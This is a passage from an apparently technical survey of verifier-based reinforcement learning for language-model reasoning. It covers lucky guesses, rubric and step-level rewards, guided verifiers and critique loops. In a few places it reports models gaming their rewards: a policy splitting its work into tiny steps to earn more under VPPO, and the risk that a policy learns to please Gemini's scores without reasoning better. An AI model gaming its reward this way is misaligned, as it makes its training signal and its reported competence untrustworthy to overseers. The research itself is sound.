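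With the same verifier, checking the reasoning raised the average by 4.6 points for the smaller policy and 3.9 for the larger. For the 14B policy, another 4.1 points of the gain over a rule-based check came from using a model that recognizes equivalent answers, rather than from checking the reasoning.

The verifier's quality matters as much as its design. Policies trained with Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B reading the reasoning did no better, or did worse, than those trained with GPT-OSS-120B reading only the answer. Across five verifiers, the verifier's accuracy on PRIME closely predicted the trained policy's average score (R² of 0.937 and 0.920, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). Five verifiers is a small sample, but the direction is plausible because a weak verifier withholds reward from sound attempts and rewards flawed ones, and the policy learns from both mistakes.

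On SuperGPQA, however, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, the 14B policy scored much lower with reasoning checks, falling from 41.26 after answer-only training to 31.60 when GPT-OSS-120B also checked the reasoning. Without SuperGPQA, its average gain would have been 6.2 points instead of 3.9. Wang and colleagues call the improvements consistent and don't explain the drop. Checking the reasoning is probably not the cause by itself, since the policy scored 40.44 when GPT-OSS-20B did the checking and only 28.19 with the rule-based answer check. Such uneven scores suggest that the runs were unstable or that the policy formatted its answers inconsistently on that test. Either way, a single run per setup is weak evidence for differences of a few points.

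### Paying something in between

Giving a lucky guess zero reward treats it like an ordinary wrong answer, which may be too harsh early in training. When Ding and colleagues penalized lucky guesses as heavily as wrong answers, their policy improved more slowly at first than with answer-only grading but ended up better on the 2024 AIME. They concluded that lucky guesses help a model progress while it can't yet solve a problem properly, but harm it later.

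Their method, FAPO, therefore gives +1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a lucky guess and −1 for a wrong answer. Because each attempt is compared with the others in its group, a lucky guess has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once the reverse is true. Nobody has to decide when to switch from encouraging lucky guesses to discouraging them. In the circle problem, the lucky guess gets +0.44, the same as at half reward. If the policy improves until five attempts are sound and two are wrong, the same lucky guess gets −0.44.

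FAPO needs a judge that is both fast and accurate, but Ding and colleagues found that small models flag too much, including fractions that the policy had not simplified. So they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning. It earned reward for the right verdict, but when it correctly flagged a lucky guess, it lost some reward if it pointed to a step far from the actual error. Without this penalty, the judge could quite often be right by luck when it answered "flawed", because it would never have to show where the flaw was. When the policy was trained with this judge, the share of lucky guesses fell, and the policy scored higher than one trained only on answers at nearly every checkpoint on two AIME tests and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

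*Miracle Steps* went further and graded solutions on a ten-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a *rubric* for each training problem, listing what earns points, such as stating a strategy, proving the required properties and linking them to the conclusion. The rubric had to accept any valid method. Gemini then scored many sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its scores. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model's score, divided by ten, replaced the answer check as the reward.

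When the rubric model gave 0 points to a correct answer, the reasoning was flawed 98.2% of the time, but even at 10 points it was flawed 17.6% of the time. The model still detected lucky guesses better than the alternatives the researchers tried, with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general model given a list of typical flaws and 0.38 for a process reward model.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with this rubric reward and compared it with the same model trained on answers only. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is similar to CoT-Pass@K, with 1,024 attempts and Gemini judging the reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model scored 26.7% after answer-only training and 62.6% after rubric training, a difference of about eleven problems.

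With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely misses a flaw can accept a lucky guess. If a problem produced 50 lucky guesses and Gemini had an independent 3% chance of missing the flaw in each, it would accept at least one of them 78% of the time. Such misses would inflate both models' scores, but probably the answer-only model's more, because in the human check Gemini missed the flaws in 8 of that model's 152 lucky guesses and only 1 of the rubric-trained model's 153. Missed flaws are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two models.

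The kinds of flaws also changed. These counts come from right answers with flawed reasoning, leaving out any solution to which Gemini gave a perfect score:

| Kind of flaw | After answer-only training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors irrelevant to the answer | 67 | 118 |

Minor errors became more common because the policy wrote longer solutions and checked its own results, which gave it more chances to slip. On the reflection problem, where the answer-only model had confused single steps with whole moves, the rubric-trained model proved that two moves return any point to its start and correctly concluded that six moves do too. While checking this move by move, it then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Counted strictly, this solution is still a lucky guess, even though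 its argument for the answer is complete.

The weakness of this evidence is its reliance on Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, filtered the training problems, scored the solutions used to train the reward model, and judged the final results. A policy could learn to produce what Gemini scores highly without reasoning better. However, the researchers checked 1,320 of Gemini's rubric scores by hand and found only 19 wrong, with similar error rates on the two models' attempts.

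The human labels give a more independent comparison and show a smaller gain. With four attempts per problem, the answer-only model produced 403 right answers, of which the annotators judged 251 sound. The rubric-trained model produced 457, of which 304 were sound, a 21% increase in sound solutions. But the number of right answers with unsound reasoning barely changed, from 152 to 153, so their share of all right answers fell only from 38% to 33%.

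### Crediting the good part of a wrong attempt

The designs so far deal with right answers reached through flawed reasoning. Checking the reasoning can also help when the answer is wrong, because an attempt that fails at step nine may have eight good steps that grading only the answer would discourage.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong attempts and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. They also had a model continue from such openings on the 2025 AIME. On 8 of the 30 problems, at least one continuation succeeded where all 32 ordinary attempts had failed. The comparison favors the continuations, since they sampled 32 from every opening, up to 1,024 per problem, and some of the successes may reflect the extra tries.

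Their training method, VPPO, uses a process reward model only to locate the first error. Every token in a right-answer attempt gets a value of 1. In a wrong attempt, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each value, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that in the circle problem one of the five wrong attempts is sound for its first half, while the others go wrong immediately. That attempt averages 0.25, so the group's average is 3.25 / 8, or about 0.41. Its first half gets +0.09 and its second half −0.41, whereas answer-only grading would have given every token in the attempt the same negative number. The method doesn't penalize the lucky guess, which still gets +0.59.

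Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of single attempts was:

| Policy | GRPO, answer only | Answer plus average step score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

The middle column used the same kind of step-by-step information, but averaged the scores into a single reward for the whole attempt, and it did worse than ignoring the steps. Step scores are noisy, and averaging them tells the policy nothing about which step to change. VPPO asks the scorer only for the position of the first error, a task with a definite answer. (In an early version, the policy earned more by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last stretch before the error.)

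VPPO also gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt in a group fails, which happens often. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection, DAPO-MATH. After a full pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. Withholding reward from lucky guesses can only make groups with no reward more common.

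VeriGate applies step scores only to these all-zero groups. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, then compares these totals across the group. When a group contains both successes and failures, it uses ordinary GRPO with the answer check. Agrawal and colleagues restrict step scores this way because they found the scores least reliable on hard problems, where the scorer gave many correct solutions low marks. The compromise is a little awkward, since hard problems are also where the all-zero groups occur. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

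### Steps that a program can check

If model judges are the weak point, fixed rules could replace them. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) does this for risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge how far they can trust a medical study. Official guidelines define the criteria and how individual judgments lead to the final rating, so a program can check the intermediate decisions. Rewarding those decisions gave an F1 score 6.5% higher than rewarding only the final label, and the model's steps agreed with its conclusions more often. The approach needs guidelines this explicit, which few fields have.

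School mathematics offers a substitute, namely worked solutions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps whose numbers matched a step in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. No judge was involved. They compared it with an answer-only reward and with mixtures of the two:

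| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the best accuracy, ten points above the answer-only reward, but the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues' own measurements contradict both claims in their abstract, that this reward made the steps more valid and the solutions closer to the reference length. The steps-only model wrote long solutions that repeated and contradicted themselves, perhaps because the reward credited a matching number even if it didn't follow from the previous line. Adding a small weight on the final answer seems to have corrected this, although each result comes from one training run and validity was scored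 on only 45 problems.

This reward also differs from a verifier's judgment of whether the reasoning is sound. A correct solution whose steps differ from the reference's would score poorly, and the reward gives a tiny model something close to a demonstration of the expected calculation. The study is better evidence that denser feedback helps a very weak model than that checking reasoning would help a strong one.

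### Penalizing only demonstrated errors

Another response to unreliable verifiers is to act only on their reliable verdicts. A failed unit test proves that a program has a bug, but a program that passes the available tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry for a model that checked solutions to olympiad mathematics problems for errors. When the model reported an error, the answer was wrong 96% to 97% of the time. But it reported errors in only 9% to 13% of the solutions with wrong answers, and 44% to 46% of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

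Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected attempts and does not directly reinforce accepted ones. If the verifier accepts *c* of the *G* attempts in a group, the loss that training minimizes is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{\text{rejected } i}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability of attempt *i* under the current policy, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>*) is its probability under a reference copy of the model, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is strong while the rejected attempt is about as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and fades once it has become much less likely. If the verifier rejects the whole group, *c* is 0, so the factor *c*/*G* leaves the policy unchanged. This is because making a bad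 attempt less likely must make something else more likely, and when every attempt was rejected, there is no evidence that the alternatives are better.

In the circle problem, an answer check accepts three of the eight attempts, so NOPO penalizes the five wrong ones at 3/8 strength and doesn't penalize the lucky guess. If a verifier also shows that 2πr is the wrong formula, NOPO penalizes the lucky guess too, and the strength falls to 2/8. Missing a flaw therefore does little harm, because NOPO doesn't directly reinforce accepted attempts. False rejections would still do harm, so the method needs a verifier that makes very few of them. Gemini's 17% false-rejection rate in the *Miracle Steps* check would be too high.

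Xu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on code, logic and mathematics. NOPO, a negative-only method, reached an average pass@16 of 52.9% and 52.1%, compared with 48.9% and 48.3% for GRPO using the same verdicts as rewards. On the olympiad problems, the only task where a language model did the checking, NOPO led GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 with the larger. A negative-only method has little to learn from when the verifier flags only one in ten wrong answers.

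NOPO also has much lower single-attempt accuracy than GRPO. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the smaller model solved 26.9% of problems on one attempt with NOPO, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%, and 37.2% with GRPO. With 512 attempts, it solved 67.0% with NOPO but only 48.5% with GRPO, which was less than the untrained model's 51.1%. Avoiding known errors preserves a variety of approaches but does little to make the best one the most likely.

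### Whether feedback on steps is inherently easier to learn from

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcome feedback is no harder statistically than learning from feedback on every step. Coverage means, roughly, that the training data include enough of the situations a good policy would encounter. The researchers infer that the gaps seen in practice probably come from the algorithms, not from too little information in the final verdict.

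Liu and colleagues consider a tree of reasoning steps, *H* layers deep, in which correct paths are rare. They prove that with a standard training algorithm and a reward only at the end, the policy needs on the order of 2<sup>*H*</sup>/*H* samples to become nearly optimal. With credit for the steps before the first error, it needs on the order of *H*. For twenty steps, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

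The assumptions account for the difference. A policy that almost never reaches a right answer has no coverage of good solutions, so it can't learn from an answer check until it happens to find one, which step feedback helps it do. Once the policy succeeds fairly often, the coverage assumption becomes more reasonable and the theoretical advantage of step feedback shrinks. This fits the large gain from step rewards in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it supports using step scores only where every attempt fails, as VeriGate does.

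Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show that a designer can get step scores from outcomes alone. The designer has some policy finish the solution many times from before the step and many times from after it, then measures how much the step changes the chance of a right answer. The paper proves that such scores can serve as a process reward that is optimal for reaching right answers. But if a problem asks for the area of a circle of radius 2, writing 2πr makes the right answer, 4π, very likely, so the step would score high even though the formula is wrong.

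## Correcting the model step by step while it is solving

The policy receives the step scores described in the previous section only after it finishes an attempt, when an early mistake may have spoiled the rest of it. In Sun and colleagues' Guided Verifier system, the verifier can flag a flawed step before the policy builds on it.

### What the policy and the verifier see

The policy and the verifier both start as copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. Sun and colleagues trained the verifier on 2,792 dialogues in which a simulated student works through a problem and a simulated teacher comments on each step. GPT-4o judged every student step ten times, and they kept a label only if at least seven of the ten judgments agreed.

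These dialogues contain few errors to learn from. They include 24,946 labels for sound steps and 1,406 for flawed ones, or about one flawed step for every two dialogues. A verifier that passed every step would agree with 94.7% of the labels.

The verifier then stays frozen while the policy trains on Geometry-3k, a set of geometry problems. An episode goes like this:

1. The policy reads the problem, its own earlier steps and the verifier's latest comment, then writes up to six short steps.
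2. The verifier reads the problem and everything the policy has written, but none of its own earlier comments. It returns a comment and a score, 1 for sound or 0 for flawed.
3. The two alternate until the verifier sends a stop marker or has had ten turns.

Sun and colleagues hide the verifier's earlier comments from it because it might otherwise pass a step merely for following its advice. Neither model sees the reference answer, so the verifier has to judge each step from the problem alone.

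Written as a formula, the reward described earlier is

$$R = 0.8\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{N}{T}\right) + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where *N* is the number of flagged turns out of *T*, and the answer and format terms are each 1 or 0. One flag in five turns costs a right answer 0.02, and the most it can lose is 0.1. Sun and colleagues also expect this small penalty to wean the policy off the verifier's help.

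The penalty does little to discourage a lucky guess. In the circle problem, all eight attempts are correctly formatted. If the policy ignores every comment, and the verifier flags nothing in the two sound solutions, all of the lucky guess and half of each wrong attempt, their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.15 respectively. The corresponding advantages are +1.37, +1.12 and −0.77. Training still reinforces the 2πr method almost as strongly as the correct one, so any improvement in the reasoning has to come from the corrections themselves.

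### Right answers with flawed derivations

The verifier's instructions conflict when the answer is right but the derivation is wrong. The verifier must look for errors first at every turn, but it must also stop as soon as the policy gives a correctly formatted final answer. The stopping rule does not require the answer or the reasoning to be correct.

In several of the paper's sample exchanges, the verifier accepts flawed reasoning. In one, the policy must find which labeled coordinate on a unit circle equals sin 310°, which is about −0.77. After one correction, the policy places point C at (0, −1) and chooses its *y*-coordinate, reasoning that no other point has a negative *y*-coordinate. The choice is right, but a point at (0, −1) has a *y*-coordinate of −1, not −0.77. The verifier still scores the step as sound, asks only for proper formatting, and stops.

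Another problem asks how far to rotate a line. The policy first answers 50°, and the verifier replies that the rotation is 20°, although its instructions forbid revealing the result. The policy then repeats the 20° and justifies it partly by claiming that the complement of 70° is 50°, when it is 20°. The verifier stops there too.

In a problem about two crossing chords, the verifier sends back a right answer with a flawed derivation. The policy had reached the correct option, 35°, through a geometric theorem that doesn't exist. The verifier's comment identifies the invented theorem, but its score still marks the step as sound, so the flaw would not have been penalized during training. The comment then suggests judging by eye which of the remaining options fits the figure. The policy writes that it will inspect the figure and keeps 35°, and the verifier accepts the answer even though the new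 argument is also unsupported.

In a problem about a circle and a chord, the verifier also wrongly rejects the policy's correct angle of 40°, but its feedback includes a rule that gives the same angle. The policy uses that rule to derive the angle again and keeps its answer, so the mistake only adds an extra round.

Sun and colleagues describe another failure, a miscount of baseballs, as a case where the verifier misled a policy that might have been right. In the transcript, however, the policy is the first to write that each of four buckets holds 6 balls. The verifier misses the error and confirms the number, so the total comes out as 24 instead of 20. All of these are hand-picked exchanges from testing, so we can't tell from them how often each outcome occurs.

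### When correction helps more than it harms

Sun and colleagues model a solution as *T* steps, all of which must be sound. Let ε be the chance that the policy gets a step wrong, *m* the chance that the verifier misses the error, and *f* the chance that it rejects a sound step. Without a verifier, the chance of a fully sound solution is

$$P_{\text{alone}} = (1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If the verifier never rejects a sound step, a step fails only when the policy makes an error and the verifier misses it, which has probability ε*m*:

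$$P_{\text{guided}} = (1-\varepsilon m)^T$$

With false rejections, a step succeeds in two ways. Either the policy gets it right and the verifier passes it, or the policy gets it wrong and the verifier catches it:

$$P_{\text{guided}} = \big[(1-\varepsilon)(1-f) + \varepsilon(1-m)\big]^T$$

Suppose a solution has ten steps, the policy errs on 5% of them, and the verifier misses 40% of the errors.

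| Setup | Chance that all ten steps are sound |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 60% |
| Verifier with no false rejections | 82% |
| Verifier that rejects 2% of sound steps | 67% |

A false-rejection rate of only 2% removes about two thirds of the benefit, because there are nineteen sound steps for every flawed one. Guidance helps only if the errors it corrects outnumber the sound steps it spoils:

$$\varepsilon(1-m) > (1-\varepsilon)f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f < \frac{\varepsilon(1-m)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

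Here the break-even rate is about 3.2%. At 5%, the chance of a sound solution falls to 50%, below what the policy achieves alone. Both the gain and the loss grow with longer solutions. A better policy makes fewer errors to correct, so it needs a more careful verifier.

Sun and colleagues don't report either error rate for their verifier, so we can't tell which side of the limit it falls on. As a rough comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely rejected 17% of sound solutions in the human check from the previous section. If each solution had ten steps and false rejections were independent across steps, the rate would be about 1.8% per step, fairly close to the limit.

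The formula's most generous assumption is that every detected error gets corrected. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a test-time system that separates detection from repair. When a check fails, a controller interrupts the model, identifies the inconsistent claim and has the model redo the step, but doesn't supply the correct derivation, so the model may get it wrong again. If only half of the detected errors in the example get repaired, the 67% falls to 57%, and the policy would do better alone.

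The formula overstates the harm of false rejections because it counts each one as a lost solution, though the policy with the 40° angle recovered. If the policy recovers from nine in ten false rejections and repairs half of the detected errors, the figure is 69%. The formula also assumes that error rates are constant from step to step. It counts a solution as a success only if all the reasoning is sound, which is a stricter standard than the right answer that earns most of the reward.

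### Discarding a rejected step and trying again

A different break-even condition applies if a rejected step is thrown away and the policy writes a new one. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this design mathematically. Its verifier reads the problem and the solution so far, and decides whether the last step is valid, assuming the earlier ones are.

With the numbers above, 93.1% of proposed steps are sound and pass, 2% are flawed and pass, and the other 4.9% go back for another try. So 97.9% of the steps that enter the solution are sound (93.1 / 95.1), and the chance that all ten are sound rises from 67% to 81%. A false rejection now leads only to a retry. Guidance helps whenever *f* + *m* is less than 1, so a verifier that misses 40% of errors could reject almost 60% of sound steps before it did harm, compared with 3.2% in Sun and colleagues' formula. This assumes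 unlimited, independent retries, and the model would get stuck if the verifier always rejected the same valid step.

Balcan and colleagues prove that such filtering can turn a weak generator (their term for the model that proposes steps) into a reliable one. A generator with a 30% chance of getting each step right would complete a correct ten-step solution about six times in a million. With a perfect verifier and up to twenty tries per step, it would succeed more than 99% of the time. If the tries run out, the system answers "I don't know". With an imperfect verifier, the rate of missed flaws limits how often the system produces an incorrect solution, while false rejections mainly make it give up more often.

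The result requires a verifier that judges progress as well as validity, since a series of true statements can fail to bring the generator closer to a solution. It also applies to the generator and verifier working together, because the generator never changes and would be as weak as before without the verifier.

A verifier that is still learning can make many more mistakes if it must never miss a flaw. Suppose the right checking rule is one of 1,024 candidates. A verifier that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the verifier must never pass a flawed step, it can accept a step only when all the remaining candidates accept it. In the worst case, each false rejection then eliminates only one candidate, so the verifier makes 1,023 mistakes. For the family of rules that produces this worst case,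 allowing a single missed flaw reduces the total to one mistake.

If a verifier learns only from exchanges supervised by a perfect verifier, its training data never include what the generator writes after a sound step is rejected. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which such a rejection makes the generator propose a wrong step that those exchanges don't contain. With *n* training exchanges and a family of rules of complexity *d*, such a verifier either rejects a constant share of sound steps or misses flaws at a rate of at least order *d*/*n*. A verifier that learns from its own exchanges can reduce the rate of missed flaws to roughly 1/*n*.

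Guided Verifier is closer to the first case, because its verifier learns from dialogues simulated in advance and then stays frozen. In *Video-FLAIR*, Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) tested whether updating a verifier helps, although theirs only grades finished attempts. They retrained it every 100 updates, using the policy's highest- and lowest-rewarded attempts. On EMMA, an image-reasoning benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter policy scored 25.7 without the verifier's reward, 26.1 with a frozen verifier and 27.3 with an updated one. On two other benchmarks, the frozen verifier did slightly worse than no verifier. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a frozen verifier becomes less useful as the policy changes.

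### Separating better reasoning from help at test time

Sun and colleagues compared guided training, which they call Guided-GRPO, with ordinary GRPO. They used MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, and MMMU, which covers many other subjects as well. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Policy's training | Verifier at test time | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
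| None | None | 46.83 | 62.44 |
| None | Not fine-tuned | 45.69 | 63.00 |
| None | Fine-tuned | 47.23 | 64.22 |
| GRPO | None | 47.77 | 67.33 |
| GRPO | Fine-tuned | not reported | not reported |
| Guided-GRPO | None | not reported | not reported |
| Guided-GRPO | Not fine-tuned | 49.62 | 69.56 |
| Guided-GRPO | Fine-tuned | 51.07 | 72.11 |

The full system beats plain GRPO by 3.3 points on MathVerse and 4.8 on MMMU. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because only the guided policy had a verifier during the test.

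Giving an untrained policy the fine-tuned verifier adds only 0.4 points on MathVerse and 1.8 on MMMU. Fine-tuning the verifier adds about 1.5 points on MathVerse, with or without guided training of the policy, and between 1.2 and 2.6 on MMMU. Guided training has the largest effect, adding 3.8 points on MathVerse and 7.9 on MMMU when the policy is used with the fine-tuned verifier.

Sun and colleagues describe testing the trained policy without the verifier and print a prompt for the test, but none of their tables reports the score. That score would show what the policy itself has learned. If the verifier helped the trained policy only as much as it helped the untrained one, the policy alone would score about 50.7 and 70.3, still ahead of GRPO. The true figures could be much lower, because the policy received the verifier's comments throughout training.

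Some other results suggest that performance does depend on the verifier. When Sun and colleagues paired guided policies with different verifiers, the MMMU score ranged from 59.44 with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to 72.11 with their own verifier. The lowest score is below that of the untrained policy working alone. They call these plug-in verifiers, which suggests that only the verifier changed, though they don't say so outright.

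Skill at solving problems doesn't seem to make a model a better verifier. Sun and colleagues saved copies of the policy at five points in its training and used each as the verifier. On MathVerse, the untrained copy did best, at 49.62, and the most trained one reached 49.44.

Guidance also failed to help when the whole problem was in the image. On that version of MathVerse, the 8-billion-parameter system scored 42.01, compared with 42.39 for plain GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter system scored 40.86, compared with 47.46 for plain GRPO. The verifier probably misreads many of the same images as the policy.

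The paper's prose sometimes disagrees with its tables:

- It reports that adding a verifier to an untrained 4-billion-parameter policy beats GRPO on MathVista by 69.40 to 68.75. The first number is an algebra score and the second a geometry score. GRPO is ahead on both subjects, by 70.11 to 69.40 and 68.75 to 67.79.
- It reports that an untuned verifier raises the 8-billion-parameter policy's MathVista score from 67.31 to 69.75, which again compares geometry with algebra. Geometry actually fell to 63.46, while algebra rose from 64.06.
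- It describes the fine-tuned verifier as outperforming GPT-4o in that role, next to MathVerse scores of 51.07 and 52.34. The claim is true only on some of the other tests, such as MMMU.
- It gives the full system's score on text-only MathVerse problems as 53.43 in one table and 50.51 in three others. The overall score is unaffected, because it averages the other five versions of the problems.

The first two errors make a verifier without guided training look more useful than it was. None of the errors changes the comparison between Guided-GRPO and GRPO.

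### Training with help and testing without it

*SEED* (2026), a paper on training agents, uses two baselines to separate learning from continued help. Both train with written advice in the prompt, but one loses the advice at test time and the other keeps it. The difference in their performance measures how much the policy still depends on the advice.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) always removes the help before testing. During training, a teacher model studies the policy's attempts, adds strategies and hints to its prompts, and revises them as the policy improves. Tested without this help, the trained policy beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all four areas, by 7.2 points on simulated household tasks and by up to 2.0 on mathematics. This shows that a policy can keep what it learned with help, but it isn't evidence for correcting steps in particular, because the advice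 comes before the attempt.

Help that doesn't adapt can be worse than none. When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of published strategies on the household tasks, the policy finished 8.1 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. They also give a formula that shows when help is useful. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures, and so teaches the policy something, is

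$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With groups of eight attempts and the example verifier with no false rejections, guidance raises the policy's success rate from 60% to 82% at a 5% error rate per step. But the share of mixed groups falls from 98% to 80%, because every attempt succeeds in more groups. At a 30% error rate, success rises from 3% to 28%, and the share of mixed groups from 20% to 93%. Guidance therefore adds most to the training signal on problems the policy nearly always fails.

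*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that intervenes only when every attempt in a group has failed. One copy of the policy, which can see the criteria for success, looks for the step where the attempt went wrong. A second copy rewrites that step, and a third rejects the rewrite if it gives away the hidden criteria. The system also discards rewrites that the policy would have been very unlikely to produce, since these can destabilize training. On a set of customer-service tasks for a telecom company, plain GRPO did not improve the success rate, which stayed at 36.84%. Across five benchmarks, the paper's method consistently outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning.

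Seeing the criteria probably matters a great deal. In *InT* (2026), a model compares its own attempt with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a replacement. On hard problems, continuing from that replacement led to more correct answers than starting over, using hints, or continuing from a correction written without the reference. Sun and colleagues' verifier writes all of its corrections without a reference solution.

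The method in *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to Guided Verifier. On mathematics problems, the policy writes 512 tokens at a time, and a judge reviews each chunk, up to four times per attempt. If the judge finds an error, the system deletes everything from the first wrong step onward and inserts a correction of at most 64 tokens, and the policy continues from there. In Guided Verifier, the wrong step stays in the solution. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage because the policy learns how to recover, but if the episode ends well, training reinforces the error along with the recovery.

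MInTRL also compares aided attempts with unaided ones. The policy tries each problem several times without help, and the average reward of those attempts is the baseline for all the others. If the policy succeeds alone a quarter of the time, an aided success gets an advantage of +0.75. Aided successes therefore can't raise the baseline for the policy's unaided attempts.

The judge's corrections are sometimes wrong and matter less as the policy improves. The researchers therefore switch the judge off after an initial phase and finish with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the policy is already working alone before training ends. With 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the method beat the strongest competing method by up to 9.44 points on mathematics and programming tests.

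Performance was best with a moderate amount of intervention, and the researchers offer a simplified theory of why. If the policy would write each needed correction itself at least one time in ten, two corrections can help it reach solutions up to 100 times rarer than those it would find by sampling alone. More corrections can reach still rarer solutions, but eventually these are so unlike the policy's own output that it can no longer learn from them.

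## Sending a finished attempt back with a critique

A verifier can also wait until the policy has finished, then return the whole attempt with a critique. Waiting means it can't stop the policy from building on an early mistake, but it can see where every step led before judging. Wu and Raghunathan use this approach in a loop of verdict, critique and revision, which they limited to 20 rounds in their tests.

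Sending attempts back can improve the final answer in two ways: the verdict filters out wrong attempts, and the critique helps the policy revise them. Suppose the policy gets 20% of its first attempts right, the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and there is no round limit. If revisions are right no more often than first attempts, the loop ends on a right answer 37% of the time. Critiques that made 40% of revisions right would raise this to 49%. If the verifier instead accepted only 10% of wrong answers, the figure would be 70%, even with useless critiques. Both improvements together would give 82%. A loop can therefore seem to repair mistakes when the verifier is mostly selecting among independent tries.

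### Teaching a verifier to explain mistakes

An answer key can train the verdict, but it can't show whether a critique has found the actual mistake. Wu and Raghunathan's method, self-trained verification, relies on the fact that mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution at hand. The same model, Qwen3-8B, plays two roles. The teacher's prompt includes a reference solution and the student's does not. Training goes like this:

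1. The policy writes an attempt at a training problem.
2. The student reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a verdict and a critique.
3. The teacher, which also has the reference solution, computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's text, and what it would have preferred.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If *x* is the problem, *y* the attempt and *s* the reference solution, the loss is

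$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{JS}\big(V_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\|\,V_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y,s)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

The first term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two roles' outputs. The second, weighted by λ, comes from reinforcement learning that rewards the student for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

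It matters that the student writes the text in step 2. When Wu and Raghunathan had it imitate the teacher's critiques instead, the loop did not improve. They suspect that once the student strayed from the teacher's wording, it faced text unlike anything in its training.

They tested the verifier on two sets of about 150 competition problems. Qwen3-8B solved the "hard" problems in fewer than 20% of its tries and never solved the "hardest" in 32 tries. With the untrained Qwen3-8B as policy, the trained verifier raised final-round accuracy on the hard set from 20.6% to 27.4%. A model four times larger, working alone, reached 17.8%. Training the verifier only on verdicts helped slightly. On the hardest problems in a science benchmark, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. At equal compute, revising usually beat sampling new attempts,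 but not for a policy that was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and not trained to use critiques.

One problem defines a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2,020, after which each term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The policy took the limit to be the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010, but the right answer is 1347. The untrained verifier accepted the policy's answer. The trained verifier rejected it, correctly stating that the repeated averaging leads to a different limit, but didn't explain how to find that limit.

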